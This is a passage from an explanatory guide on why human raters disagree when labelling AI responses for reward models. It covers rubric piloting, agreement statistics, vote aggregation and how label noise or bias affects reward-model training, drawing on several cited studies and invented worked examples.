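One method compares ratings sentence by sentence, and the other first combines them into a yes/no verdict on the whole answer. For that verdict, one incorrect sentence makes the answer incorrect, and one relevant sentence makes it relevant.

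Bologna and colleagues suggest that a physician can check whether a sentence is correct by comparing it with medical knowledge, whereas the relevance of an answer often depends on several sentences together. Judging how well an answer communicates risks is harder still, because the physician has to notice what the answer leaves out. One physician commented that highlighted text was tricky to judge because it also had to be put in context.

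Sentence-level judgement took nearly twice as long, averaging 459.8 seconds per answer against 239.3. The physicians found it harder but were about equally confident in both sets of ratings. Much of the extra time may be unnecessary, since ratings based on three sentences correlated above 0.8 with those based on six.

The kappas may overstate how well the physicians agreed about errors. The correctness rating, averaged over the three kinds of answer, was about 0.88 out of 1 for whole answers and 0.97 for sentences. If two raters each approved a random 97% of answers, they would agree 94% of the time. For a yes/no verdict, that gives a Randolph's kappa of 0.88, even though they agreed about the errors only by chance. The average relevance rating fell from about 0.85 for whole answers to 0.72 for sentences, and its kappa fell too. The results therefore show that physicians rarely contradicted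 each other about the correctness of sentences, but they are much weaker evidence that the physicians found the same mistakes.

Each physician judged six answers a second time, but the results were inconclusive. Self-agreement on correctness was lower for sentences (86.4%) than for whole answers (97.2%), although agreement between physicians was higher for sentences. On communication of risks, self-agreement was higher for sentences (66.7%) than for whole answers (47.2%). The researchers consider this sample too small to support recommendations.

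The unit of judgement also affected which answers scored well. Physician-written answers received 0.78 for correctness when raters judged whole answers and 0.99 when they judged individual sentences. These answers were the shortest on average, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters mistook length for accuracy. Sentence-level judgement may have removed this bias, but it can miss faults across sentences, such as two pieces of advice that are each safe alone but contradict each other.

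CQA-EVAL provides only indirect evidence about explicit rules, because it varied how much text the physician judged at once, while both groups of ratings had a detailed codebook. Smaller units do not necessarily mean more rules, since a designer could write one strict rule for a whole answer or ask for a free opinion on every sentence. However, the study suggests that a procedure suited to judging correctness can make judgements of relevance less consistent.

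Communication of risks might benefit from a different kind of rule. The paper defines it as whether an answer "details all potential consequences", which is hard to apply to a question such as what causes ringworm. With a list of the warnings each answer needs, raters would answer a few yes/no questions instead of searching for anything missing. Bologna and colleagues propose testing such checklists. Someone would still have to decide which risks belong on the list, and the physicians might disagree about that instead.

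### The same instructions across different topics

Agreement can also vary by subject when the instructions stay the same. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, experts followed one set of guidelines for every topic. They judged how well each report met the user's need and how useful, complete and coherent it was. The guidelines set no fixed weights but ranked the four qualities, with the user's need first, for cases where they favoured different reports. Experts also had to match at least 80% of the researchers' labels on 20 practice pairs before starting.

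| Topic | Fleiss' kappa | Approximate raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | 0.503 | 75% |
| Science and technology | 0.476 | 74% |
| All topics | 0.428 | 71% |
| Daily life | 0.371 | 69% |
| Arts | 0.348 | 67% |

(The raw figures for single topics are calculated from the kappas, on the assumption that experts chose each side about half the time.)

The order is what the invented variances would predict if values matter more in the arts than in law, but the gap is modest, at about eight percentage points of raw agreement. It may have other causes, such as the two reports being closer in quality in some subjects or experts knowing less about some subjects. Every group used the guidelines, so the figures measure agreement under the same rules, not how much the rules increased it.

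The project's researchers flagged any batch of labels with a kappa below 0.4 for review. The average kappa for the arts was below that level, so careful work on the arts would trigger a review more often than equally careful work on law. If reviewers responded by pressing experts to agree, they could remove differences in taste that the researchers had deliberately allowed.

Even in medicine, general rules may leave most disagreement unresolved. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examines physicians' labels in a benchmark that already uses explicit criteria. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to individual cases. So little of the disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others, which a clearer standard could reduce.

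Missing information seems to explain a small part of the remaining disagreement. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a case had gaps that more context could have filled. If physicians would otherwise disagree on 20% of cases, that would raise the figure to about 39%. Genuine medical ambiguity had no detectable effect (odds ratio 1.01). But the gaps explained only about 3% of the variance in disagreement, and the study could not account for most of the variance. Unlike the invented variances above, real data rarely show how much disagreement comes from slips rather than differences in values.

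### What raters disagree about in chat responses

For ordinary preference labels, the causes of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 help to show where a rule could make a difference:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | What a rule could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% | Set an expected length for each kind of request |
| Format | 20% | 32% | Say when lists and headings are suitable |
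| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% | Say which interpretation to prefer, or when to ask the user |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Very little, short of imposing a style |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% | Describe the reader |
| Choice between two refusals | 20% | 0% | State how the model should refuse |
| Errors | 14% | 24% | Supply a reference answer or require fact-checking |

(A pair could have several causes, and the table leaves out three smaller categories about safety, capabilities and whether to refuse at all.)

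An unclear prompt is the easiest case for a rule. For example, one user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One response described itself as a robust and scalable database server, while the other displayed a database prompt, ready for a command. Raters who prefer different responses may have different ideas about what the user wanted. Instructing them to reward the response that continues the role-play would lead many of them to agree, and few people would object to that rule.

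Another user asked for a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. A rule can require both a usable recipe and invented words, but once both responses satisfy it, the choice depends on which poem the rater likes. More rules, such as one that counts the invented words, could settle that choice too and would produce consistent labels, but they wouldn't make the winning poem any better.

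Verbosity falls between these cases. If the rubric doesn't mention length, raters may disagree because they interpret "better" differently, or because they agree on its meaning but prefer different amounts of detail. Zhang and colleagues' categories are a more reliable guide to how the responses differed than to why each rater chose one. A rule about length would remove both kinds of disagreement from the labels, even though the second is a difference in preference and not a misunderstanding.

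These shares come from two datasets dating from 2024 and earlier. Newer models may make fewer plain errors or refuse differently, which would change the mix of causes even if raters' tastes stayed the same.

### Writing rules for questions about values

On contested subjects, people disagree about the rules themselves. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) collected criteria from about 1,000 people in 19 countries for *CoVal*, an OpenAI dataset. For each prompt, participants ranked four responses, then rated six possible criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts with an average of 15.4 criteria each.

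Some of these criteria are incompatible. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant's criterion is to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it, while another's is to include relevant Islamic context. Clearer wording would not resolve this conflict, because both criteria are already clear enough.

OpenAI therefore released two versions of CoVal. CoVal-full keeps the conflicting criteria with their ratings, while CoVal-core keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt. On universal basic income, for example, the core criteria include evidence from real trials and thorough arguments on both sides, so that users can reach their own conclusion.

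In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked new responses to 140 of the prompts. People preferred the response with the higher score under the criteria in a little over 60% of individual comparisons. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking in about three quarters of comparisons (75% for CoVal-full and 76% for CoVal-core). As in JudgmentBench, pooling many people's choices made the match look much closer than it was for individuals.

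The core criteria predicted the crowd's ranking as well as the full set did. A criterion that matters greatly to a small group has little influence on an average ranking, so dropping it barely reduces accuracy by this measure. The result therefore does not show that the conflicting criteria were mostly noise. Hitzig and colleagues say that CoVal-core often reflects the dominant views among their participants, and they warn that on prompts where people are split, a single score represents one particular compromise.

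The follow-up has other limits. A model had rewritten one of the three responses in each ranking to satisfy the criteria. The match with the crowd's ranking was lower on the original responses, at 0.61 for CoVal-full and 0.58 for CoVal-core, although the researchers caution against comparing the two sets directly. Nobody tested whether people agree more when they judge with these criteria, so CoVal is more useful as a record of which rules people want than as evidence that the rules make labels reliable.

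### Labels that express no settled preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many preference labels don't reflect a view the rater holds. They draw on survey research from the 1960s, in which the political scientist Philip Converse found that people often gave unrelated answers when asked the same political question at different times. People with no opinion may still answer, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

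Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no real preference.
- A constructed preference is one that the rater forms on the spot, from whatever seems important at that moment.
- A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the task or from a rater who misunderstood it.
- A genuine preference stays reasonably stable when the time or the wording changes.

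One analysis looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated AI responses on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another. The analysis classifies the ratings of the greeting as non-attitudes because the greeting gives almost no basis for a preference. It classifies the ratings of the neutral reply as constructed preferences because that reply could reasonably seem either balanced or evasive.

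Researchers examined 44 cases in which a person's ratings of identical material differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. The sample contained only inconsistent ratings, so it doesn't show that most labels are non-attitudes. The researchers acknowledge that distinguishing non-attitudes from constructed preferences is a matter of judgement.

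In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. Three pairs of prompts had the same meaning but different wording, and raters' scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to essentially the same request in different words.

The less consistent half of the raters scored harm 13.2 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistency were only random noise around a common view, removing those raters should not shift the average in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that treating all labels as equally meaningful can bias the result.

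Part of the link between consistency and severity may come from the measure itself, because a rater who gives almost every prompt a score near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering would then remove lenient raters as well as careless ones, even though lenience can be sincere. The flipped labels show that the choice of raters matters, but they don't show that the filtered labels are more accurate. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

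Explicit rules can make labels reliable even when raters have non-attitudes, meaning no real preference between the options. If the rubric says to prefer the shorter of two greetings, raters who care about neither will agree with each other and repeat their labels reliably, but their labels will reflect the rule rather than a preference they hold. Allowing ties or leaving such pairs out would describe the raters' views better.

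### Disagreement as error and as information

One position is that disagreement is mostly error, which the designer should reduce. A model has to give one response to each prompt, and training works better with a clear target. Raters also slip, misread instructions and miss facts, so keeping every label would preserve many mistakes. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, offers some support. Its annotators reviewed their own disagreements and sorted them by cause. They had originally given identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. Once they corrected errors and accepted different answers that were equally right, agreement was at least 72% on every question.

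The same data also support the opposite position, that disagreement is information to keep. Most of the disagreements that remained after the review were subjective, usually because annotators interpreted the comment differently. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues for this position on a related task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It treats disagreement as a sign that several interpretations coexist, and recommends that developers model them instead of reducing them to one answer.

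Discarding that information causes problems in evaluation. Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges consistently picked a winner for pairs on which people disagreed, so in those cases the evaluations penalised models for asking users to clarify an unclear prompt or for refusing an unsafe one. A developer who had seen the disagreement could have removed the prompt or accepted both behaviours.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because each is persuasive about different sources of disagreement. Accidental clicks are not worth preserving, but a majority vote does not make one sincere view of polygyny correct. Ambiguity is harder to settle. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) treats errors from ambiguity in the task as largely unavoidable, and random errors, such as those from fatigue or lack of expertise, as reducible. Treating ambiguity as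 largely unavoidable seems too pessimistic for a rubric with an undefined word, which the designer can quickly rewrite, but more plausible for a prompt that supports two readings, since only the user knows which one was meant.

Ghafouri and colleagues raise a problem with preserving disagreement: two labels may differ because neither rater had a preference. A model that learns to represent both views would then represent views that neither rater holds. The designer needs some evidence that a disagreement would happen again before preserving it.

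### Telling the sources apart in a dataset

Agreement coefficients can't identify the source of a disagreement, but a few inexpensive tests can narrow it down:

| Test | What the result suggests |
|---|---|
| Give raters the same pair again some days later | Changed labels point to slips or unsettled preferences |
| Reword the prompt or rubric without changing its meaning | Changed labels point to preferences that raters form on the spot |
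| Supply the relevant fact and ask again | Changed labels point to missing knowledge |
| Ask which response the rubric favours, then which one the rater prefers | Disagreement on the first question points to different readings, and disagreement only on the second to different values |
| Compare each rater's choices on many similar pairs | A steady leaning points to values or to a private reading of the rubric |
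| Have raters review their disagreements together | They may admit errors, accept both answers or stand by different views |

Each test has weaknesses. Raters who review a disagreement may defend a mistake out of pride or give in to a confident colleague. A model can learn a steady leaning, which *Beyond Consensus* calls systematic variation, but the leaning doesn't necessarily reflect the rater's values. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every test of consistency, even if the designer meant "practical". Asking raters to explain the criterion in their own words is a better way to catch this misreading.

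The designer should also avoid inferring the source of disagreement from the labels alone. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), five people labelled each item under revised guidelines. All five gave different labels only about 1% of the time, which the paper takes as a sign that the remaining disagreements did not come from unclear guidelines. This is weak evidence because, if there were five options, five people choosing at random would all differ only 3.8% of the time. Two clear but incompatible readings of a guideline would also produce splits of three to two, never five different labels.

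Combining several tests gives a rough estimate of how much each source contributes. In an invented example, two raters disagree on 30% of 200 pairs, and each repeats 90% of their own labels when they see the pairs again. If their settled views were identical, slips alone would make them disagree on 10% of pairs. If their settled views differ on a share s of the pairs:

disagreement = 10% × (1 − s) + 90% × s

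A disagreement rate of 30% gives s = 25%. The designer then supplies the missing facts, clarifies the rubric and has the raters label the pairs again after each step:

| Stage | Observed disagreement | Pairs on which settled views differ |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 30% | 25% |
| After supplying facts | 26% | 20% |
| After also clarifying the rubric | 18% | 10% |

Missing knowledge accounts for about 5% of the pairs, different readings for 10% and different values for the last 10%. The calculation assumes that slips are independent and equally common throughout. With 200 pairs, each observed rate has a margin of error of five or six percentage points, so the split is only approximate.

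The clarified rubric must define its terms without telling raters which values to apply. If it also told them to prefer shorter answers, some of the fall from 26% to 18% would come from overruling raters who like detail, and the designer would mistake their views for misunderstandings. Asking raters for both the rubric's verdict and their own preference records the difference, so the designer can use the existing labels if they later decide that raters' views should count.

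## Piloting a rubric and deciding whether the labels are fit for training

The tests that separate raters' slips from misreadings of the rubric and differences in values cost least before the main labelling starts. If a designer finds an undefined word in the rubric only after the pilot, they may have to pay for every label again instead of losing a few hundred.

### The procedure in order

1. Draft the rubric, then ask someone who did not write it to apply it to a few pairs and explain its terms.
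2. Have at least two raters label the same pilot pairs independently. They should resemble the people who will do the main work, because a rubric that is clear to its authors may confuse everyone else.
3. Read every disagreement and sort it by cause: a slip, a different reading, a missing fact or different values.
4. Revise the rubric where raters read it differently, and add reference answers where they lacked facts. Differences in values need a rule only if the designer wants all labels to follow one standard.
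5. Retest the revised rubric on pairs that nobody has discussed.
6. Qualify raters for the main work on pairs with settled answers.
7. Mix repeated pairs and pairs with known answers into the main work, without telling raters which they are.
8. Compare results from week to week to catch drift, which is a gradual change in how raters judge.
9. Store every rater's original label, with the date, the version of the rubric and any answers to separate questions.

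The retest needs new pairs because raters usually agree on a pair once they have discussed it. If a project measured agreement on 100 pairs and the raters had already settled 50 of them together, true agreement of 70% would look like 85%. *FREA* (2026), a benchmark of chemical reactions, avoided this by leaving discussed reactions out of its agreement analysis. Its two annotators labelled and discussed 50 proposed reactions under a draft guideline, then independently labelled the 759 reactions in the analysis under the final guideline.

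Repeating a pilot until agreement looks good can also mislead. Suppose raters agree on 75% of pairs, revisions don't help, and the designer stops once raters agree on at least 40 of 50 fresh pairs. Each round has a 26% chance of reaching that target by luck, and the chance of reaching it at least once in three rounds is about 60%. The designer should therefore stop revising, collect one more set of pairs, and report the agreement on that set only.

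*ShiJianBench* (2026), which tests AI investment advisers, repeated its pilot until agreement was stable. It also had two people who had not helped develop the guideline label 30 random episodes. Their agreement was 0.90 for logic and 0.78 for realism, while the original annotators had weighted kappas of 0.75 and 0.71. Thirty episodes are too few to show that the newcomers agreed more, but the result gives no sign that the guideline works only for people who helped develop it.

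### The workflow in the Thomson report

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe a workflow for expert raters in an appendix to *Thomson*, their report on a language model for legal, tax and journalistic work. They use the experts' labels as the standard for checking AI judges.

Before any expert sees a guideline, the team screens it for eight kinds of fault that Ruan and colleagues identified, such as ambiguous definitions, unclear rating scales, missing edge cases and unwarranted assumptions about what raters already know. Ruan and colleagues found at least one of these faults in 77% of the evaluation guidelines they analysed. A language model drafts each guideline, people revise it, and a model then checks the revision for remaining faults.

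Experts next label a small calibration batch independently, discuss their disagreements and help the team update the guideline. They then label the full set. The team measures agreement and sends only the disputed items back to the raters. A neutral expert, chosen in advance, decides any case that two raters cannot settle. The team uses the reconciled labels as the standard, rather than a majority vote. Chen and colleagues also advise matching raters to questions in their own narrow speciality, since an experienced cardiologist may not be competent to judge a radiology question.

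This advice comes from practice. The appendix does not compare projects that used the workflow with projects that did not, and it gives no data for the claim that skipping calibration is the most common cause of low agreement. The steps are sensible, but two of them need additions. The calibration batch deliberately contains many edge cases, which helps find gaps in the guideline but probably understates agreement on ordinary items. A designer who wants to predict agreement in the main work also needs a random sample. If only disputed items go back to the raters, nobody reviews the items on which both raters made the same mistake. Sending back a random sample of the agreed items would expose some of these mistakes.

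Regular feedback can raise agreement between annotators. In *Applicability Condition Extraction for Therapeutic Drug-Disease Relations* (2026), two graduate students marked the conditions under which a drug treats a disease, in batches of 200 abstracts. A third annotator, one of the paper's authors, settled their disagreements, and the students saw the corrected labels before starting the next batch. Their agreement rose from 61% at first to 86% in the final batch. They may have learned the third annotator's habits as well as the guideline, so accuracy may not have risen as much as agreement.

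### A worked pilot

In this invented pilot, two raters independently compare 100 pairs of responses to everyday writing requests. The rubric says to prefer the more complete response and allows no ties. The raters agree on 68 pairs. Each chooses the left-hand response half the time, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.36. The designer reads the 32 disagreements, along with the raters' written reasons, revises the rubric and has the same raters label 100 fresh pairs:

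| Cause of disagreement | First pilot | Change to the rubric | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different readings of "complete" | 13 | Count only what the prompt asks for | 5 |
| Unclear how to treat broken word limits | 8 | Allow 10% over the limit | 2 |
| Missing fact | 4 | Supply reference answers | 2 |
| Slip | 3 | None | 4 |
| Different tastes | 4 | None | 5 |
| Total | 32 | | 18 |

Agreement has risen from 68% to 82% and kappa from 0.36 to 0.64. To find out whether chance could explain the gain, the designer calculates its standard error:

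standard error = √(0.68 × 0.32 / 100 + 0.82 × 0.18 / 100) = 0.060

The 95% confidence interval for the gain in raw agreement is 14 ± 11.8 percentage points, or about 2 to 26. With chance agreement at 50%, kappa changes twice as fast as raw agreement, so its gain of 0.28 has an interval of about 0.04 to 0.52. The gain is probably real, but it could be tiny or very large. With only 50 pairs in each round, the interval for raw agreement would be about −3 to 31 points, so the designer could not rule out that nothing had changed.

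The separate intervals for the two kappas, 0.18 to 0.54 and 0.49 to 0.79, overlap slightly. This doesn't contradict the result, because two intervals can overlap even when the interval for their difference excludes zero.

The revised rubric may not account for all of the improvement, because the raters had also gained practice and the fresh pairs may have been easier. To separate these effects, the designer could give two new groups of raters the same amount of training, one on the old rubric and one on the new, and have both label the same fresh pairs.

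When agreement rises, the designer also needs to check accuracy. Suppose the designer had planted a serious error in one response in each of 20 pairs per round. The two raters chose the sound response in 31 of 40 judgements in the first round and 36 of 40 in the second. These numbers are too small to prove an improvement, but a clear fall would have been a sign that the new rules were making raters agree on worse answers.

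### Revised instructions in Multimodal RewardBench

Published pilots rarely include before-and-after figures, but *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) includes some. The benchmark tests how well AI judges evaluate responses to prompts that combine text and images. For the general prompts, three expert raters judged whether each of two responses was correct, then chose the better one or called a tie.

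In the pilots, raters flagged doubtful faults as well as clear ones. For example, some questioned whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil when the picture didn't show which. The researchers told raters to focus on major errors and defined these for images, reasoning and knowledge. They also told raters to count major omissions, so "this is a photo of a person" would fail as a detailed caption.

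| Measure | Before the revisions | After |
|---|---|---|
| All three raters gave the same verdict on correctness | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Preferences did not conflict | 0.63 | 0.75 |

The first row corresponds to pairwise agreement of about 74% before the revisions and 83% after.

The researchers changed several instructions at once and do not report how many items the pilots contained, so we can't tell from the figures which change helped or how precise the gain is. The new standard may also have raised the agreement expected by chance, because raters who overlook minor errors will probably call more responses correct. If three raters labelled at random but said "correct" half the time, all three would agree on 25% of responses. If they said it 80% of the time, that would rise to 52%. The share of "correct" verdicts before and after the change would show how much this matters, and every pilot report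 should include it.

The final instructions contain a mistake, even though agreement between raters had risen. They list a reasoning error as a major error but define it as "fully addressing the question with accurate reasoning and a consistent final answer", which describes a good response. Raters probably understood what the researchers meant, but a new reader asked to explain each term would probably have caught the mistake.

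Yasunaga and colleagues then removed pairs on which the three raters gave three different preferences or the majority called a tie. This is reasonable for a benchmark, which needs clear answers. But a judge's accuracy on the benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well it judges close pairs, and a training set filtered the same way would lack such pairs.

### Qualifying raters and watching for drift

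*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* gave experts a 20-pair practice test with a pass mark of 16. A test this short often passes weak raters and fails good ones. A rater who would match 70% of the researchers' labels in the long run has a 24% chance of passing, and one who would match 85% has a 17% chance of failing. With 50 pairs and a pass mark of 40, these chances are 8% and 12%. Longer tests cost more, so a designer might give everyone the 20-pair test and then give a second test only to raters who score near the pass mark.

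During the main work, 5% of each batch consisted of pairs with settled answers. The project paused and retrained any expert whose accuracy on them fell below 80% "across a sliding window of 50 items". If this means 50 pairs with settled answers, the check was very slow, since an average expert would have seen only about 55 in the whole project. If it means 50 pairs of any kind, the window would hold just two or three with settled answers, and a single mistake would trigger a pause. Pairs that were new to the experts would also have made a better check, because the settled pairs came from the calibration set and experts may have recognised some from their own practice round.

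The project also used checks that didn't depend on knowing the correct answers. It flagged pairs that an expert judged in under three minutes, because careful reading took 10 to 15 minutes, and it limited experts to 30 pairs a day. The lead annotator also reviewed a random 2% of finished labels and every label that experts had marked low-confidence.

A rater who mislabels pairs with known answers but labels repeated pairs consistently has probably misread the rubric. One who changes many labels may be tired or have no real preference. Twenty repeats are too few to judge one rater precisely, but they can reveal someone who is guessing, and the pooled results from all raters show how stable the labels are.

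*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on AI characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, illustrates why drift is hard to diagnose. A reward model trained on preference labels up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of the labels in that month's batch of static chats, but only 56% to 58% of those in the October, November and December batches. The guidelines had changed very little, but the raters might have changed how they judged, or the conversations and responses might have changed. If raters had judged a fixed set of old pairs with every batch, a change in their labels on that set would have suggested that their judgments had changed. It would also help to have new raters judge the set, since the original ones may remember it.

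### Combining several raters' labels

When three raters split two to one, the designer can use the majority's choice, ask someone to decide, or keep all three votes:

| Method | What the reward model receives | Where it works well | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | One winner | Occasional slips by competent raters | It removes sincere minority views and keeps errors that most raters share |
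| Adjudication | The winner chosen by a further person or after discussion | Facts and written rules | The label may reflect the adjudicator's taste |
| All votes | A preference of two thirds | Sincere differences in values | Slips count as opinions |

Adjudication can require fewer labels than a majority of three. If every rater is independently right 82.7% of the time, two raters will agree on 71.4% of pairs, and the other 28.6% will need a third label. If the third rater is equally accurate, the final labels will be right 92% of the time, the same as with a majority of three, because a third vote can't overturn two matching ones. The project collects an average of 2.29 labels per pair instead of 3. If the adjudicator is always right, accuracy rises to 97%, and the remaining errors are pairs where both raters made the same mistake, so the adjudicator never saw them.

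That 3% holds only if the raters' errors are independent. It would be far higher for the novices in the medicine example, who usually approved the same dangerous answers.

The adjudicator also needs the right expertise. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), on false statements in medical text, recruited medical experts and fact-checkers as adjudicators, separately from its first annotators. Like anyone who checks existing labels, an adjudicator should choose before seeing the earlier votes.

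Keeping all votes preserves the most information, but three votes measure the balance of opinion only roughly. If 80% of possible raters prefer response A, three random raters will choose it unanimously 51% of the time, and a majority of them will choose response B 10% of the time. A reward model can partly make up for this imprecision by learning from many similar pairs. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares training on vote shares with training on the majority's choice. It also tests models that predict both the average and the spread of scores for each response, so that a divisive response can be distinguished from one that everybody finds mediocre.

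A project can combine methods, letting an expert settle factual disputes and keeping the votes on matters of taste, as long as its records show which method produced each label.

### What inconsistency does to a reward model

Suppose 90% of raters would prefer response A to response B if they made no slips, but 20% of labels are flipped at random. The share of labels for A is then:

0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.74

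In the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap that fits a preference share is the natural logarithm of the odds. A 90% preference corresponds to a gap of ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20, and a 74% preference to ln(0.74 / 0.26) = 1.05, so the flips cut the learned gap by more than half.

| True preference for the better response | Share after 20% random flips | True gap | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
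| 75% | 65% | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79.4% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

Random flips pull every preference towards 50%, but never past it as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped. A reward model with enough data will therefore still score the better response higher, but it needs more labels to do so. With 20% flips, each preference is only 60% as far from an even split as it would be without them, so detecting a slight preference takes about 2.8 times as many labels (1 / 0.60²). Flips also make strong preferences look more like moderate ones. The score gap for a dangerous error that 99% of raters would reject ends up not much larger than the gap for a fault that 90% would reject.

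Smaller gaps also weaken the later training of the language model. Halving every gap would have the same effect as doubling the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, so a developer could compensate by lowering the penalty.

A shared bias is harder to correct. Suppose that 20% of labels go to the longer response regardless of its quality, while the others are free of slips:

| True preference for the better response | 20% random flips | 20% to the longer response, better one is shorter | 20% to the longer response, better one is longer |
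|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 48% | 68% |
| 90% | 74% | 72% | 92% |

In the first row, a shorter response that most raters would have preferred now loses. Collecting more labels only increases the reward model's confidence in the wrong order. Unlike random flips, the bias raises the scores of long responses across many prompts, so the language model can earn more reward by writing more.

In a reliability check, random flips lower agreement, while a bias that all raters share can raise it. Many mistakes are partly random and partly biased. For instance, tired raters may make more mistakes on long responses, which introduces an unintended bias.

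### Does agreement between raters limit a model's accuracy?

When experts compared research reports in one study, their pairwise agreement was 71.4%, which the researchers describe as a "practical upper bound" for any model trained on the labels. The researchers' own system matched 65.7% of the labels in a test set, and they conclude that most of its remaining errors come from ambiguous pairs.

Agreement is not a true limit, however. A model can exceed it, just as it can exceed one rater's retest rate, because both raters make errors. If each rater is right with probability p and their errors are independent:

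agreement = p² + (1 − p)² = 0.714, so p = 0.827

majority of three is right = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.92

A model that was always right would match one expert's label 82.7% of the time and the majority's label 92% of the time. The test set used majority labels, so 92% is the relevant figure under these assumptions. A score of 65.7% would mean the system was right on about 69% of pairs, well below a single expert's 82.7%.

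Pairs differ in difficulty, which weakens this result but doesn't restore the original limit. For each pair, let p now be the share of possible raters who prefer the more popular response. A model that always picks this response matches a random rater with probability p. Two random raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never higher than p. Given 71.4% agreement across all pairs, the best possible model would match a single expert between 71.4% and 82.7% of the time, and the majority of three experts between 71.4% and 92% of the time.

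The lowest value applies if everyone agrees on 43% of the pairs and opinion is evenly divided on the other 57%. The researchers' limit would be correct in that case, but three votes per pair aren't enough to tell how close the data come to it. The experts were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs, close to the 57.1% predicted if errors are independent. This doesn't confirm that errors are independent, because with three votes between two options, the pairwise agreement rate determines the unanimity rate. More votes on a sample of pairs would help, because evenly divided pairs would stay divided while slips would show up as a small minority.

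The other assumptions can fail too. Two raters who are right 95% and 74% of the time would also agree on about 71% of pairs, and a designer who knew this would give the first rater's labels more weight. If raters share a mistaken belief, their agreement will overstate their accuracy, and a model that judges the pairs correctly will score badly against their labels. On pairs that depend on taste, "right" can only mean the more popular choice.

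In *TaP* (2025), a language model did exceed human agreement. On 300 sampled pairs, human annotators agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time, while agreement between a person and a model reached 90.33%, the highest of several comparisons. That is close to the 89% that a model without errors would reach if people agreed 80% of the time and made independent mistakes. It doesn't establish that the model was right, since the person and the model could share a bias.

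### Training on labels with different levels of agreement

*CharacterFlywheel* tested whether a reward model needs consistent labels. For each pair of responses from real user conversations, three annotators judged how engaging the responses were. The researchers then built three training sets from the same annotations. The first kept only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed. The second kept every label, including conflicting ones. The third kept every pair but gave each one label drawn at random from its three.

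They trained two kinds of reward model on each set. One scores each response separately, and the other compares two responses directly. The table shows how often the models predicted the labels in held-out data:

| Training labels | Separate scores, unanimous test | Direct comparison, unanimous test | Separate scores, random-label test | Direct comparison, random-label test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
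| No training on these labels | 66.84% | 67.08% | 59.01% | 59.10% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 70.86% | 72.87% | 59.02% | 60.60% |
| All labels | 70.59% | 72.08% | 58.94% | 61.50% |
| One random label per pair | 70.96% | 72.50% | 60.18% | 60.70% |

For both kinds of model, results on the unanimous test pairs differed by no more than one point across the three training sets. Paying for three labels per pair and discarding the pairs on which raters disagreed had no visible advantage. We would expect this from the calculation about random flips, since the better response keeps its lead when the noise is random.

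The choice of test labels mattered much more. Training on unanimous pairs improved the model that scores responses separately by 4.02 points on the unanimous test and by 0.01 points on the test with random labels. Anyone testing only on single labels would have concluded that the training did nothing. A project with a limited budget might therefore collect one label for most training pairs and several for each test pair. The unanimous test is also biased because it leaves out the pairs that people find difficult, so a developer should report both results.

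The experiment does not settle the matter for other tasks. Fewer pairs are unanimous, so the training sets differed in size as well as consistency, and cleaner labels may have made up for a smaller set. The report gives neither the sizes nor margins of error for this comparison, and differences of less than a point could easily be due to chance. Engagement is a matter of taste, and the researchers caution that factual tasks may need stricter agreement. The experiment also did not compare novices with experts or test labels that share a bias.

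*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reports that reward models trained on preferences it classes as robust generalised better than models trained on ambiguous or non-robust ones. This is less reassuring than the previous finding, but the two are compatible because the classes appear to depend on how pairs behave during training, not on how often raters agreed. A pair can still be useful for training when raters disagree about it, and a label can be wrong even if they were unanimous.

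### Accepting, relabelling or redesigning

| What the designer finds | Decision |
|---|---|
| Agreement holds up on fresh pairs, raters do well on known pairs, and the remaining disagreements are occasional slips | Accept |
| Raters hold steady, opposing views, and the project is meant to record opinions | Accept, with every vote kept |
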